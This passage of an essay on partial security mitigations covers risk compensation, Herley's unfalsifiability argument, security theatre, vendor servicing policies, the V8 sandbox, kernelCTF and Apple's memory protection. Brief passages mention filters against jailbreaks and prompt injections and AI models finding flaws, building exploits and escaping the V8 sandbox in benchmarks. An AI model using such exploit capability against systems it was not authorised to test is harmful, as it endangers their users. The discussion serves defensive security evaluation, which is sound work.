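Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is about antivirus software, and it is weaker because people choose whether to install it. For *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues offered workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, between one cent and one dollar to run an unexplained program for an hour. Of the 965 people who ran it, 766 appeared to have security software. The researchers found malware on 17.6% of those machines and on 11.6% of the other 199.

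The correlation was only 0.066, and it has other possible explanations. People may install antivirus software after an infection. The researchers also identified programs only by name, and thought some of the apparent security software was probably malware in disguise. If so, a single malicious program could have caused a machine to be counted as having both security software and malware.

*Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) looked for careless behaviour directly, by observing more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveying 249 people. Antivirus users were not significantly more likely to switch off operating system updates, or to delay or decline software updates, but they were more likely to have had a virus in the past. One participant wrote, "I like to poke around on the Internet", and wanted software to clean up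 afterwards. That person's risky habits seem to be the reason for the antivirus software, not the result of it.

The strongest evidence for risk compensation among antivirus users is a survey of 1,072 people in Jardine's *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (2020). People who used commercial antivirus products were more likely to report a security incident in the past year, even after Jardine corrected for the possibility that incidents had led them to install the software. The difference shrank by about 7 percentage points for each year of use and had disappeared after five years. This may be because people gradually learn what the software can't do. But the data are self-reported, and people who keep a product for five years may differ from those who give it up.

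If a measure lets through a share q of attacks, users end up worse off only if they take enough extra risks to meet more than 1/q times as many attacks as before. The average antivirus product in Frei's tests missed 45% of exploits, so its users would have to meet more than 2.2 times as many. In the Mechanical Turk study, infections were 1.5 times as common among people with security software. If their software was as good as the products Frei tested, they would have had to meet more than three times as many attacks as people without it. That would be a large change in behaviour, so the other explanations for the correlation look more likely. The comparison is rough, because Frei tested exploits and not malware in general.

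There is some direct evidence that antivirus software can give people false assurance. Christin and colleagues studied workers who were paid to run an unknown program, and found from their forum discussions that people had rated the job as legitimate partly because their antivirus software did not complain. Such software mainly recognises malware that its makers already know about, so the lack of a warning was weak evidence that a new program was safe. False assurance does not fully explain the workers' behaviour, however, because about 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards understood that running unknown programs was dangerous and had done it anyway for the money. A Windows warning that asked for permission before the program ran made no measurable difference.

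Taking more risks isn't always bad, either. Renaud and Warkentin cite a study in which people were more willing to use their credit cards online because banks refund fraudulent charges. The refunds are partly meant to make people comfortable with a useful activity.

The evidence suggests that some people become less careful when they get a visible new protection, but it does not show that this usually cancels the benefit. Road-safety research offers a rough guide to when people will become less careful. Renaud and Warkentin report four conditions from James Hedlund: people have to notice the measure, it has to affect them, they need a reason to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. A fingerprint reader can meet all four. A stack canary does not meet the first condition for ordinary users, who have never heard of it, but programmers know about canaries and decide which flaws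 to repair first.

### Repairs that wait

In Microsoft's *Why is defense in depth so important?*, engineer Larry Osterman argues that flaws should be fixed even when they seem harmless. He imagines a component that draws images and has a buffer overflow, which a badly formed file name can trigger. Nothing that uses the component is connected to a network, so an attacker cannot reach the flaw. Osterman says the programmer should fix it anyway, because someone may write a web browser next year that uses the component and lets websites choose the file name, which would turn the flaw into a security hole.

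Osterman argues that the author of a component cannot know who will use it later. A judgement that a flaw is unexploitable may be correct today and wrong next year, even if nobody changes the code. In the FreeBSD case, the judgement would have been wrong from the start. His rule applies even when the programmer believes there are "ample mitigations in place", so it covers both kinds of mistake.

This is a good argument for repairing flaws, but it is not evidence that mitigations delay repairs. Osterman calls his example contrived, and the FreeBSD case is not a real example either, because its developers could not postpone repairing a flaw they did not know about. Documented cases are hard to find, partly because a company that gives a flaw low priority seldom publishes its reasons. Renaud and Warkentin pass on a similar worry from injury prevention, that measures adopted because "something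 must be done" create inertia and discourage the search for better ones, but this is also an argument rather than a measured effect.

Software makers also postpone repairs for reasons unrelated to mitigations. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious potential flaws by April 2026, and Anthropic was having people review its reports first to avoid overwhelming the maintainers. With such a backlog, maintainers can reasonably leave the mitigated flaws until later.

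Suppose a team knows of 100 flaws and can repair 10 a month. In random order, the average flaw waits 5.5 months. If the team repairs the 60 mitigated flaws last, those wait 7.5 months on average and the other 40 wait 2.5. Suppose the team was wrong to think three of the 60 were mitigated, as an engineer might have been about FreeBSD's canaries. On average, those three stay open two months longer than in random order, but the 40 exposed flaws close three months sooner. So the team gains from using the mitigations to set priorities, even with some mistakes.

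The gain can disappear if the mitigation also slows the repairs or if the last 60 are never repaired. If attackers try to use a flaw at a steady rate, a mitigation that stops 80% of the attempts leaves the company better off unless it makes the repair take more than five times as long. If the flaw is never repaired, the damage keeps adding up, because a fifth of the attacks still get through and that share may grow as attackers improve.

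### Why doubtful measures pile up

Mistaken beliefs about security measures could survive for years because people seldom get evidence against them. One reason, given by Herley (2016) in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, is that although a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, no observation shows that it is secure, since the attack may not have happened yet.

Nobody can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure. One example is the rule that a secure password must have more than six characters. Herley had used a six-letter lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but a supporter of the rule can say that he has been lucky. A single successful attack, however, refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. New attacks can therefore justify adding measures, but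 no evidence can justify removing one, so the list of recommended measures only gets longer.

People often make the more modest claim that a measure improves security. Researchers can compare people who use it with people who don't, but if both groups do equally well, the measure's supporters still have three replies:

- The measure is a backup and matters only when the main defence fails. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
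- Attackers are using an easier route for now and may come back to this one.
- The attack is too rare to show up. If it affects one user in a million each year, a study may need millions of users over several years.

Each of these replies may be true, but together they can protect any measure from criticism. The first is also the standard argument for defence in depth. Herley says that nobody finds out whether such measures work or which ones matter most, but he does not conclude that they are useless.

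Password advice is his main example. He found no testable claim about results to support any of the common recommendations, such as changing passwords regularly or never writing them down. Some of them are impossible to follow together. A person with 100 accounts who gave each one its own random 40-bit password would have to remember about 4,500 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. The 231 security experts in one survey disagreed widely about which advice to users was most important.

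Even simple questions can be hard to settle. In his lecture slides *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley (2016) recalls a 2009 dispute over whether websites should hide passwords as people type them. Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding them, but a week later wrote that he had probably been wrong.

A reader of Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), which drew attention to Herley's argument, objected that security is a matter of degree, so people can call one system more secure than another even if they can't call either one secure. That is true, but Herley had already dealt with it. A comparison still needs an observable result, and "more secure" has none until someone says what should happen less often.

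His remedy is for anyone who recommends a measure to state when it should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and there is no difference, the claim is false. Lifeboats should make a difference when the ship sinks, and a second layer of defence should make one when an attack has got past the first. For a second layer, the remedy therefore amounts to measuring marginal coverage. Yang's extra pack of cloud rules failed such a test, because it caught nothing that the AI judges had missed.

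Herley's argument is strongest against measures that take up people's time every day, because if adopting one was a mistake, people keep losing time to it. It is weaker against a canary, which the compiler adds without further human effort.

The false-assurance objection, like the claims that Herley criticises, is hard to disprove. A critic can blame any break-in on carelessness that the failed measure caused, and can say after a long quiet period that the careless mistake is still to come. The objection is testable only if the critic names the behaviour that should change and a comparison group, as Wimberly and Liebrock did with passwords.

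### Security theatre

Schneier popularised the term *security theatre* for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. His best-known examples come from airport security after the September 2001 attacks. As a layer, such a measure has almost no marginal coverage, but people trust it anyway. The fake fingerprint reader was pure theatre because it checked nothing and still led people to choose weaker passwords.

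Few real measures are as clear-cut, because a defence can be useless against one attack and effective against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text, for example, stopped only jailbreaks that look strange. A company could honestly sell it as protection against strange-looking prompts, but selling it as protection against all jailbreaks would be security theatre for customers whose attackers write fluent sentences. People who disagree about whether a partial mitigation is theatre may therefore have different attackers in mind, as in the dispute over filters that catch 99% of prompt injections.

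### Whether the replies answer the objection

Defenders of partial mitigations usually reply that the fault is in the description of a measure, not the measure. This is a good answer to the claim that partial mitigations create false beliefs. Nothing was wrong with FreeBSD's canaries where they existed, and an accurate description, "routines with character arrays have canaries", would have led an engineer to check the buffer's type. Some software makers now state which of their protections they guarantee and which they do not, and this helps for the same reason.

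An accurate description does not stop people from taking more risks, however. In the Mechanical Turk study, people who knew about the danger still accepted it for a dollar or less. Someone who knows exactly how well a fingerprint reader works can still choose an easier password because it is less trouble to remember. Wimberly and Liebrock's volunteers seem to have known what they were doing, since only 9.5% misjudged which of their two passwords was weaker. That may be a sensible trade when their own $5 is at stake, but a clerk who makes the same trade saves herself effort while her employer bears most of the loss if an attacker gets in.

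Describing a partial mitigation accurately doesn't prevent people from postponing the repair. A manager who is correctly told that a mitigation stops 80% of attacks may give that as the reason for leaving the flaw until next year.

A second reply is that removing a mitigation exposes people at once, while the harm from false assurance is uncertain. There is strong evidence for the immediate exposure. The standard mitigations stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym, and Carlini and colleagues credited the Linux kernel's layered defences with preventing its remote attacks from succeeding. Until a flaw is patched, many users have no protection other than these mitigations.

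Risk compensation makes removing a mitigation even more dangerous. If a company introduces a fingerprint reader, lets its staff choose weaker passwords and then removes the reader, the weak passwords remain. Health authorities faced a related choice over the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. As Renaud and Warkentin recount, some people feared that vaccinated teenagers would feel invincible and take more sexual risks. The authorities rejected this argument, which would have left many teenagers unprotected because of an effect that researchers still dispute.

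But this reply is about removing a measure that people already depend on. It is a weaker argument for introducing a new one when the company could spend the money on a repair instead. It also doesn't address the claim that the measure slows down the repair, since a mitigation can protect people today and still prolong their need for protection.

Testing is the most useful way to correct mistaken beliefs about a mitigation, because it does not depend on anyone reading a description correctly. Carlini and colleagues found the missing canary by attempting the attack, and they recommend writing exploits to decide which flaws are serious. A company that can't do this could at least check the compiled code for canaries in the routines that handle outside data.

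A test can also create false assurance if its attacker is too weak, as the four weakest models in ExploitGym were. Osterman's imaginary browser illustrates a different problem, because a test of the image component before the browser existed would have correctly shown that attackers could not reach the flaw. Test results therefore need a date and a description of the attacker, and someone has to repeat the test when the software or the attackers change.

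The better answer to risk-taking is to design the measure so that people cannot offset its benefit. Under Hedlund's fourth condition, people can compensate only if they are free to change their behaviour. The clerk's company could keep its minimum password length after adding a fingerprint reader, or replace the password with a passkey, so that she has no password to weaken. The same approach works for the email assistant if the company decides whether to give it access to the payroll folder as though the filter did not exist.

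When the company postpones a repair, it can set a deadline that the mitigation cannot extend indefinitely. It can still use mitigations to decide which flaws to repair first, as in the example of the 100 flaws, but every flaw needs a repair date. FreeBSD's repair in March 2026 was a check that the incoming message fits into the buffer, according to the developer Mark Johnston (2026) in *rpcsec_gss*. The check works whether or not the routine has a canary. The stricter compiler setting would still be worth having, because it would add canaries to other routines with integer buffers, including any with undiscovered flaws.

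## How security engineers decide what to build, rely on or drop

Anyone who relies on a protection needs to know what its maker will do when someone breaks it. Microsoft explains this for Windows in its *Security Servicing Criteria*, which date from September 2018 and were last revised in October 2024.

### Boundaries and defence-in-depth features

Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance for a reported flaw if the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it considers fixing the flaw in the next version of Windows, though it can make exceptions.

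Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, and lists ten for Windows. It intends to fix flaws in these boundaries. It also intends to fix flaws in some security features, such as disk encryption, because it knows of no design limit that would stop them from doing their job. It has no such plan for *defence-in-depth features*, which add protection but may have design limits.

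| Protection | Its purpose | Does Microsoft intend to repair a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel boundary | Keep ordinary programs away from the kernel's code and data | Yes, if severe enough |
| Virtual machine boundary | Keep one virtual machine out of another | Yes, if severe enough |
| BitLocker (disk encryption) | Keep data unreadable while the device is off | Yes, if severe enough |
| User Account Control | Ask an administrator before system-wide changes | Not by default |
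| Data Execution Prevention | Stop the processor from running data as code | Not by default |
| Address randomisation | Make memory addresses unpredictable | Not by default |

Microsoft reasons that bypassing a defence-in-depth feature does no direct harm, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a security boundary or a trick such as persuading the user to run a program. This holds for a single attack but understates the harm of a reusable bypass. A general way around address randomisation would make every memory flaw in Windows easier to exploit. Microsoft partly allows for this by improving many of these features with each release and paying researchers for some bypasses.

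Microsoft classifies Data Execution Prevention, its name for non-executable memory, as defence in depth even though it is close to a hard barrier. The company bases its categories on what it will repair, not on how hard a protection is to beat.

Microsoft also names some separations that people mistake for boundaries. Windows Server Containers keep programs apart but let them share one kernel. Microsoft doesn't promise to uphold the separation between them, so it tells anyone whose customers might attack each other to use a stronger kind of container. There is also no boundary between an administrator and the kernel, since an administrator can switch security features off. Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to protect a virtual machine from the people who run the host computer, depend on keeping administrators out of the kernel, so Microsoft does not service them by default.

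Partial protections also affect how urgently a company treats a flaw. On Microsoft's severity scale, a server flaw can be "Important" rather than "Critical" if mitigations can help prevent the worst outcome. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced a similar change for Firefox. Mozilla plans to run Firefox's graphics code in a sandboxed process on every operating system during 2026, and in March it stopped rating graphics flaws as full sandbox escapes. Such downgrades are reasonable only if the mitigation covers the flaw, and FreeBSD's canaries did not cover theirs.

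Google checks each flaw separately before treating it as covered by MiraclePtr, a protection in Chrome that makes it harder to exploit a program's use of memory it has already released. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, covered flaws have counted as stability problems, not security flaws, since Chrome 128 in 2024. To qualify, a flaw must trigger a "protected" result in a special test build. If the result is unclear, Google handles the report as a possible security flaw.

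Under this policy, a failure of MiraclePtr would turn all the downgraded flaws back into security problems, so Google offers large bounties for bypasses. Google (2025) reported that its largest Chrome reward of 2024 was $100,115 for a MiraclePtr bypass, and it has since raised the offer to $250,128. In spring 2026, after a surge of reports from people using AI, the company cut the base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500 but kept a bonus of up to $250,000 for a MiraclePtr bypass, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

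### Building a sandbox that outsiders can test

Chrome's V8 sandbox shows how a new layer can move towards becoming a security boundary. V8's developers found that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and that 60% of those flaws were in V8. They decided to use the sandbox to contain the damage from such flaws.

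Inside the sandbox, an object stores a location as a distance from the sandbox's start instead of a full memory address. An attacker who corrupts that distance can reach only memory inside the sandbox. To refer to anything outside the sandbox, the object stores the number of an entry in a table that the attacker cannot change. The developers measured a slowdown of about 1% or less on typical tasks.

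Chrome had the V8 sandbox on by default for about two years while its developers still considered it experimental. This let them check that it did not cause crashes, and attackers had to start finding ways around it. In April 2024 the team dropped the experimental label and Google began paying for bypasses. In a presentation, *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), the team answered the question of how hard the new layer would be to attack with "build it, then see what happens".

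V8's developers designed its sandbox to be testable. They defined the attacker as someone who can read and change anything inside the sandbox, built a test version of V8 that gives researchers those powers, and wrote software that detects when memory outside the sandbox has changed.

Every test of the V8 sandbox starts with V8 having already failed, so a researcher doesn't need to find a flaw in V8 first. The test therefore measures the sandbox against the attacks it is meant to stop.

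At first, Google set strict conditions for the rewards. In November 2024 it extended the rewards to any memory corruption outside the sandbox, paying $5,000 for a basic demonstration and $20,000 for a controlled change to memory. Google said at the time that the sandbox was not yet a full security boundary.

*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) describes a tool that corrupts data as V8's trusted code reads it from the sandbox. The tool found 19 flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox. The strongest AI models of 2026 also often escaped it in ExploitBench.

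These results are a reason not to rely on the sandbox alone, but they don't show that building it was a mistake. V8's developers reported that nearly all the early escapes came from simple errors that programmers already know how to prevent, such as a missing length check. Flaws in V8 itself are usually subtler, so the developers hope the sandbox will eventually be easier to defend than V8.

According to the current developer guide, V8's team assumes that an attacker can read memory outside the sandbox, for example by exploiting side effects of the processor's design. The sandbox is meant only to stop the attacker from corrupting that memory, so it isn't guaranteed to keep secrets elsewhere in the same process private.

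### Paying people to beat trial mitigations

Google tests Linux kernel mitigations through kernelCTF, a public contest it launched in June 2023 to help it measure and build them (Google, 2023). Contestants prove that an exploit works by stealing a secret from a live machine, and the top reward at launch was $133,337.

One machine runs a recent kernel, and another runs an older kernel with Google's trial mitigations. Google updates the second machine much less often, so contestants can exploit flaws there that already have a patch. Because they don't need to find a new flaw, most of the difficulty is getting past the mitigations.

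Google pays only for exploits that clearly defeat the mitigation being tested. If a mitigation protects against the use of released memory, an exploit that relies on a buffer overflow earns nothing. One trial mitigation scatters data at random among several areas of memory, so an attacker could sometimes succeed by luck. Google therefore required exploits to work at least 70% of the time. Winners also have to publish their methods, so Google can learn how the mitigation failed.

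A successful contest entry gives Google a bypass to study, but a month without one is harder to interpret. The mitigation may be strong, or the people who could beat it may be busy or earn more elsewhere. One research team used a single flaw that was already public to beat every target in the contest, including the hardened kernel.

### Apple's tests of Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a protection that the company tested for five years before releasing it in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The protection combines memory tagging with software that stores different types of data in separate areas of memory.

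The software can separate data only in blocks of 16 kilobytes, so it does not stop an attack between two small items in the same block. Apple protects those items with tags. This is tailored diversity, because Apple chose the second layer for the attacks that the first one misses. Using tags only for small items also limits the number of tag checks, which slow the processor. A third part of the system keeps the tags secret, because an attacker who learns a tag can imitate it.

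From 2020 to 2025, Apple's own attack researchers tried to defeat the design, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. They tried to rebuild exploits that attackers had used against Apple devices, substituting new flaws for those that no longer worked, but could not get any of the exploits to work again.

Old exploits are a weak test of a new protection, because their makers didn't have to get past it. Apple therefore also chose recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive the protection, and listed every way an attacker might use them. A few flaws remained usable, such as an overflow that stays inside a single item's memory, but Apple considered them too rare and unreliable to support most attacks.

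In May 2026 the security company Calif showed Apple an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Mac with the protection switched on. Its researchers found two flaws on 25 April and had the exploit running by 1 May, with help from the AI model Mythos Preview. Calif said the model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, but that getting past the new protection still took human expertise.

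Calif's exploit doesn't disprove Apple's claim, which was only that attacks would become much more expensive. The exploit starts from an account on the Mac, whereas phone spyware has to get in from outside. But Apple made its claim before attackers had models like Mythos Preview, and a small team's week of work suggests that the added cost was lower than Apple's tests implied, at least for this kind of attack.

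### Removing the flaws instead

A mitigation against memory corruption leaves the flaws in the program. Google has also tried to avoid adding new ones to Android, its phone operating system, by writing more new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. These languages check memory use automatically, so forgetting to limit the length of an input does not create a buffer overflow.

According to Google, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% for the first time in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the drop in share was not due only to an increase in other flaws.

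Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. It says this worked because flaws are concentrated in new code, since people gradually find and fix those in older code. Google also added mitigations during these years, but they make flaws harder to exploit, not less common, so most of the fall probably came from the change of language. The figures count only the flaws people found, so they could rise again if AI tools search old code more thoroughly.

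Removing a class of flaws can also shift attacks to other kinds of flaw. Google reports that the most sophisticated Android exploits now rely more on errors in a program's logic, according to heise online's *Google*. The removal still helps, because attackers have lost a method that worked in many programs and must now find mistakes specific to each one.

Mitigations are still useful for code written in memory-safe languages. Rust lets programmers switch off some checks in marked sections of code, and in 2025 Google found a memory-safety flaw in one such section before release. The company concluded that Android's hardened memory allocator, the component that assigns memory to programs, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit.

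Rewriting V8 in a safe language would leave a large part of its memory-safety problem. To run web pages quickly, V8 translates their JavaScript into machine code while they are open. Suppose a page's code processes a list of 100 items. The translator checks the list's length once and leaves out later checks as unnecessary. If the page's code then shortens the list halfway through, the machine code writes past the list's end. Rust would prevent errors in how the translator uses memory, but not errors in the machine code it produces.

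Removing the translators would not be enough either, since about half of the flaws exploited in V8 were in other parts. V8's developers estimate that removing them and rewriting the rest in a safe language would make demanding calculations 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse. The sandbox slows V8 less, and a memory-safe language could help prevent errors in it. Apple similarly uses its safe language, Swift, for new code and selected rewrites, and mitigations for the rest.

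### What a layer costs

A single 1% slowdown is easy to accept, but ten such layers would make a program about 10% slower. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, cite evidence that mechanisms that slow a system by 10% or more are rarely widely adopted. They also tested a virus scanner, an intrusion detector and an ad blocker, and found that scanning time grew roughly in line with the number of rules.

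False alarms use up staff time. Katz and Livshits cite a survey that put the average cost of responding to inaccurate warnings at $1.27 million a year. Staff considered 19% of alerts reliable but investigated only 4%. A new layer that adds more alerts than anyone can read may hide warnings from existing layers. Someone also has to keep the new layer's rules up to date.

Adding a layer can make a system less secure if the layer has security flaws of its own. Many security products run with high privileges and open untrusted files, so a flaw in one of them can give attackers a new route of attack. By contrast, an attacker who breaks the V8 sandbox is no better off than if it had never existed.

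A security product can also fail without being attacked. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update of detection rules for Falcon, a product that runs partly in the Windows kernel. One rule required a 21st input value, but Falcon supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The company later began sending such updates to customers in stages, so that a bad one would reach fewer machines before someone noticed.

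A measure of coverage leaves out the outages that a product causes. If a product has a 1% chance each year of causing an outage that costs £1 million, the company should count £10,000 a year on top of the product's price. The probability is hard to estimate, but leaving the risk out amounts to assuming that the probability is zero.

### Retiring old protections

Companies often add protections in an emergency and then forget them. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* (January 2026) describes how visitors to the software hosting site got "too many requests" errors after following a single link. Engineers traced the errors through several layers of GitHub's systems to old rules written to stop past abuse.

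GitHub's rules combined technical signs that had once marked abusive traffic with checks specific to GitHub. Of the requests with these signs, 0.5% to 0.9% also matched the checks and were blocked. The rules wrongly blocked only about three or four requests in every 100,000, but GitHub learned of these errors from complaints on social media, not from its own monitoring.

GitHub compared what each rule was blocking with what it was meant to block, and removed the rules that no longer served a purpose. It also decided to treat emergency protections as temporary unless someone makes a documented decision to keep them. This means that whoever wants to keep a rule has to justify it. Without an expiry date, an engineer who wants to remove a rule has to argue that it is useless, which Herley showed can be impossible to prove.

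GitHub didn't say how much abuse the removed rules had still been stopping. Katz and Livshits explain that this is often the hardest thing to find out. If an attack has disappeared, attackers may have lost interest in it, or the protection may be keeping them away. The attack count is zero in both cases, but removing the protection is safe only in the first.

Engineers can scale back a protection instead of removing it. For example, an intrusion detector could apply an old rule to only a sample of traffic, then go back to checking everything if the attack returned. In a simulation using about nine years of Snort's rules and data on real attacks, this reduced false alarms by about 20% but missed a moderate number of attacks.

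They advise against removing a mechanism entirely, because that could invite new waves of mass attacks. Their method suits attacks that criminals send to many people, since a few early cases can warn everyone else. It is less suitable when the first successful attack does serious damage, as with a single intruder looking for a payroll file.

A company can also set an old rule to record what it would have blocked without blocking it. If another layer stops all the same requests for a long period, the rule is probably redundant. The result applies only to the attacks that arrived in that period, so the company should be able to switch the rule back on quickly.

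### A measure that stops 30% of one attack class

Suppose the clerk's company is worried about emails that pose as a supplier and ask the accounts department to pay into a new bank account. These emails contain no malware and ask for no password, so a passkey does not help. A vendor offers a rule that holds any email whose sender's domain, the part of the address after the @, was registered less than 30 days ago. When tested on the 200 such emails the company received last year, the rule held 60, or 30%.

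The company first works out the rule's marginal coverage. Its existing filter had stopped 150 of the 200 emails, including 51 of the 60 that the rule stopped. The rule therefore stops nine more, or 18% of the 50 that reached staff. Two of those 50 emails fooled someone, at an average loss of £20,000, so each email that reaches staff costs the company £800 on average. Stopping nine would save about £7,200 a year. If those nine are crude and only half as likely to fool staff, the saving is £3,600.

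The rule costs £500 a year. It would also hold about 300 genuine emails, and an employee would need five minutes to release each one, which costs £2.50. The total is £1,250, so the rule pays for itself if it stops two extra emails a year. It runs in the company's existing mail system and needs no special privileges, so the risk of a serious outage is small.

The company can easily test the rule by sending itself a message from a newly registered domain and seeing whether the rule holds it. Measuring coverage is harder because only about four of these emails get past the filter each month, and a month's trial would probably catch one or none. Last year's emails are a better sample, but they leave out any fraud that nobody noticed, and they come from attackers who had no reason to avoid the rule. An attacker can get around it by buying a domain and waiting a month, so the company should repeat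 the test every year.

What the company tells its staff could matter more than the price. If people hear that the system now blocks fake suppliers, they may check less carefully. Before the rule, 4% of the emails that arrived fooled someone. With 41 arriving instead of 50, a rise to 4.7% would cancel the saving. The company should not tell staff that the rule protects against fraud, and should still require them to phone the supplier on a known number before changing any bank details. The people who manage the mail system should know that the rule only holds mail from new domains.

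The company should also check whether it can fix the underlying weakness, which is that one employee can change a supplier's bank details because of an email. It could set its payment software to refuse a change until a second employee has phoned the supplier. If 60 genuine changes a year each take 15 minutes, this would cost about £450 a year. If it cut the share of fraudulent emails that succeed from 4% to 0.4%, each one that arrived would cost the company £80 on average. Stopping nine extra emails a year with the email-blocking rule would then save £720, which is less than that rule costs.

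So the company should set up the second check instead of buying the rule. If the payment software can't enforce the check until next year, the rule is worth having in the meantime, set to expire the day the check begins.
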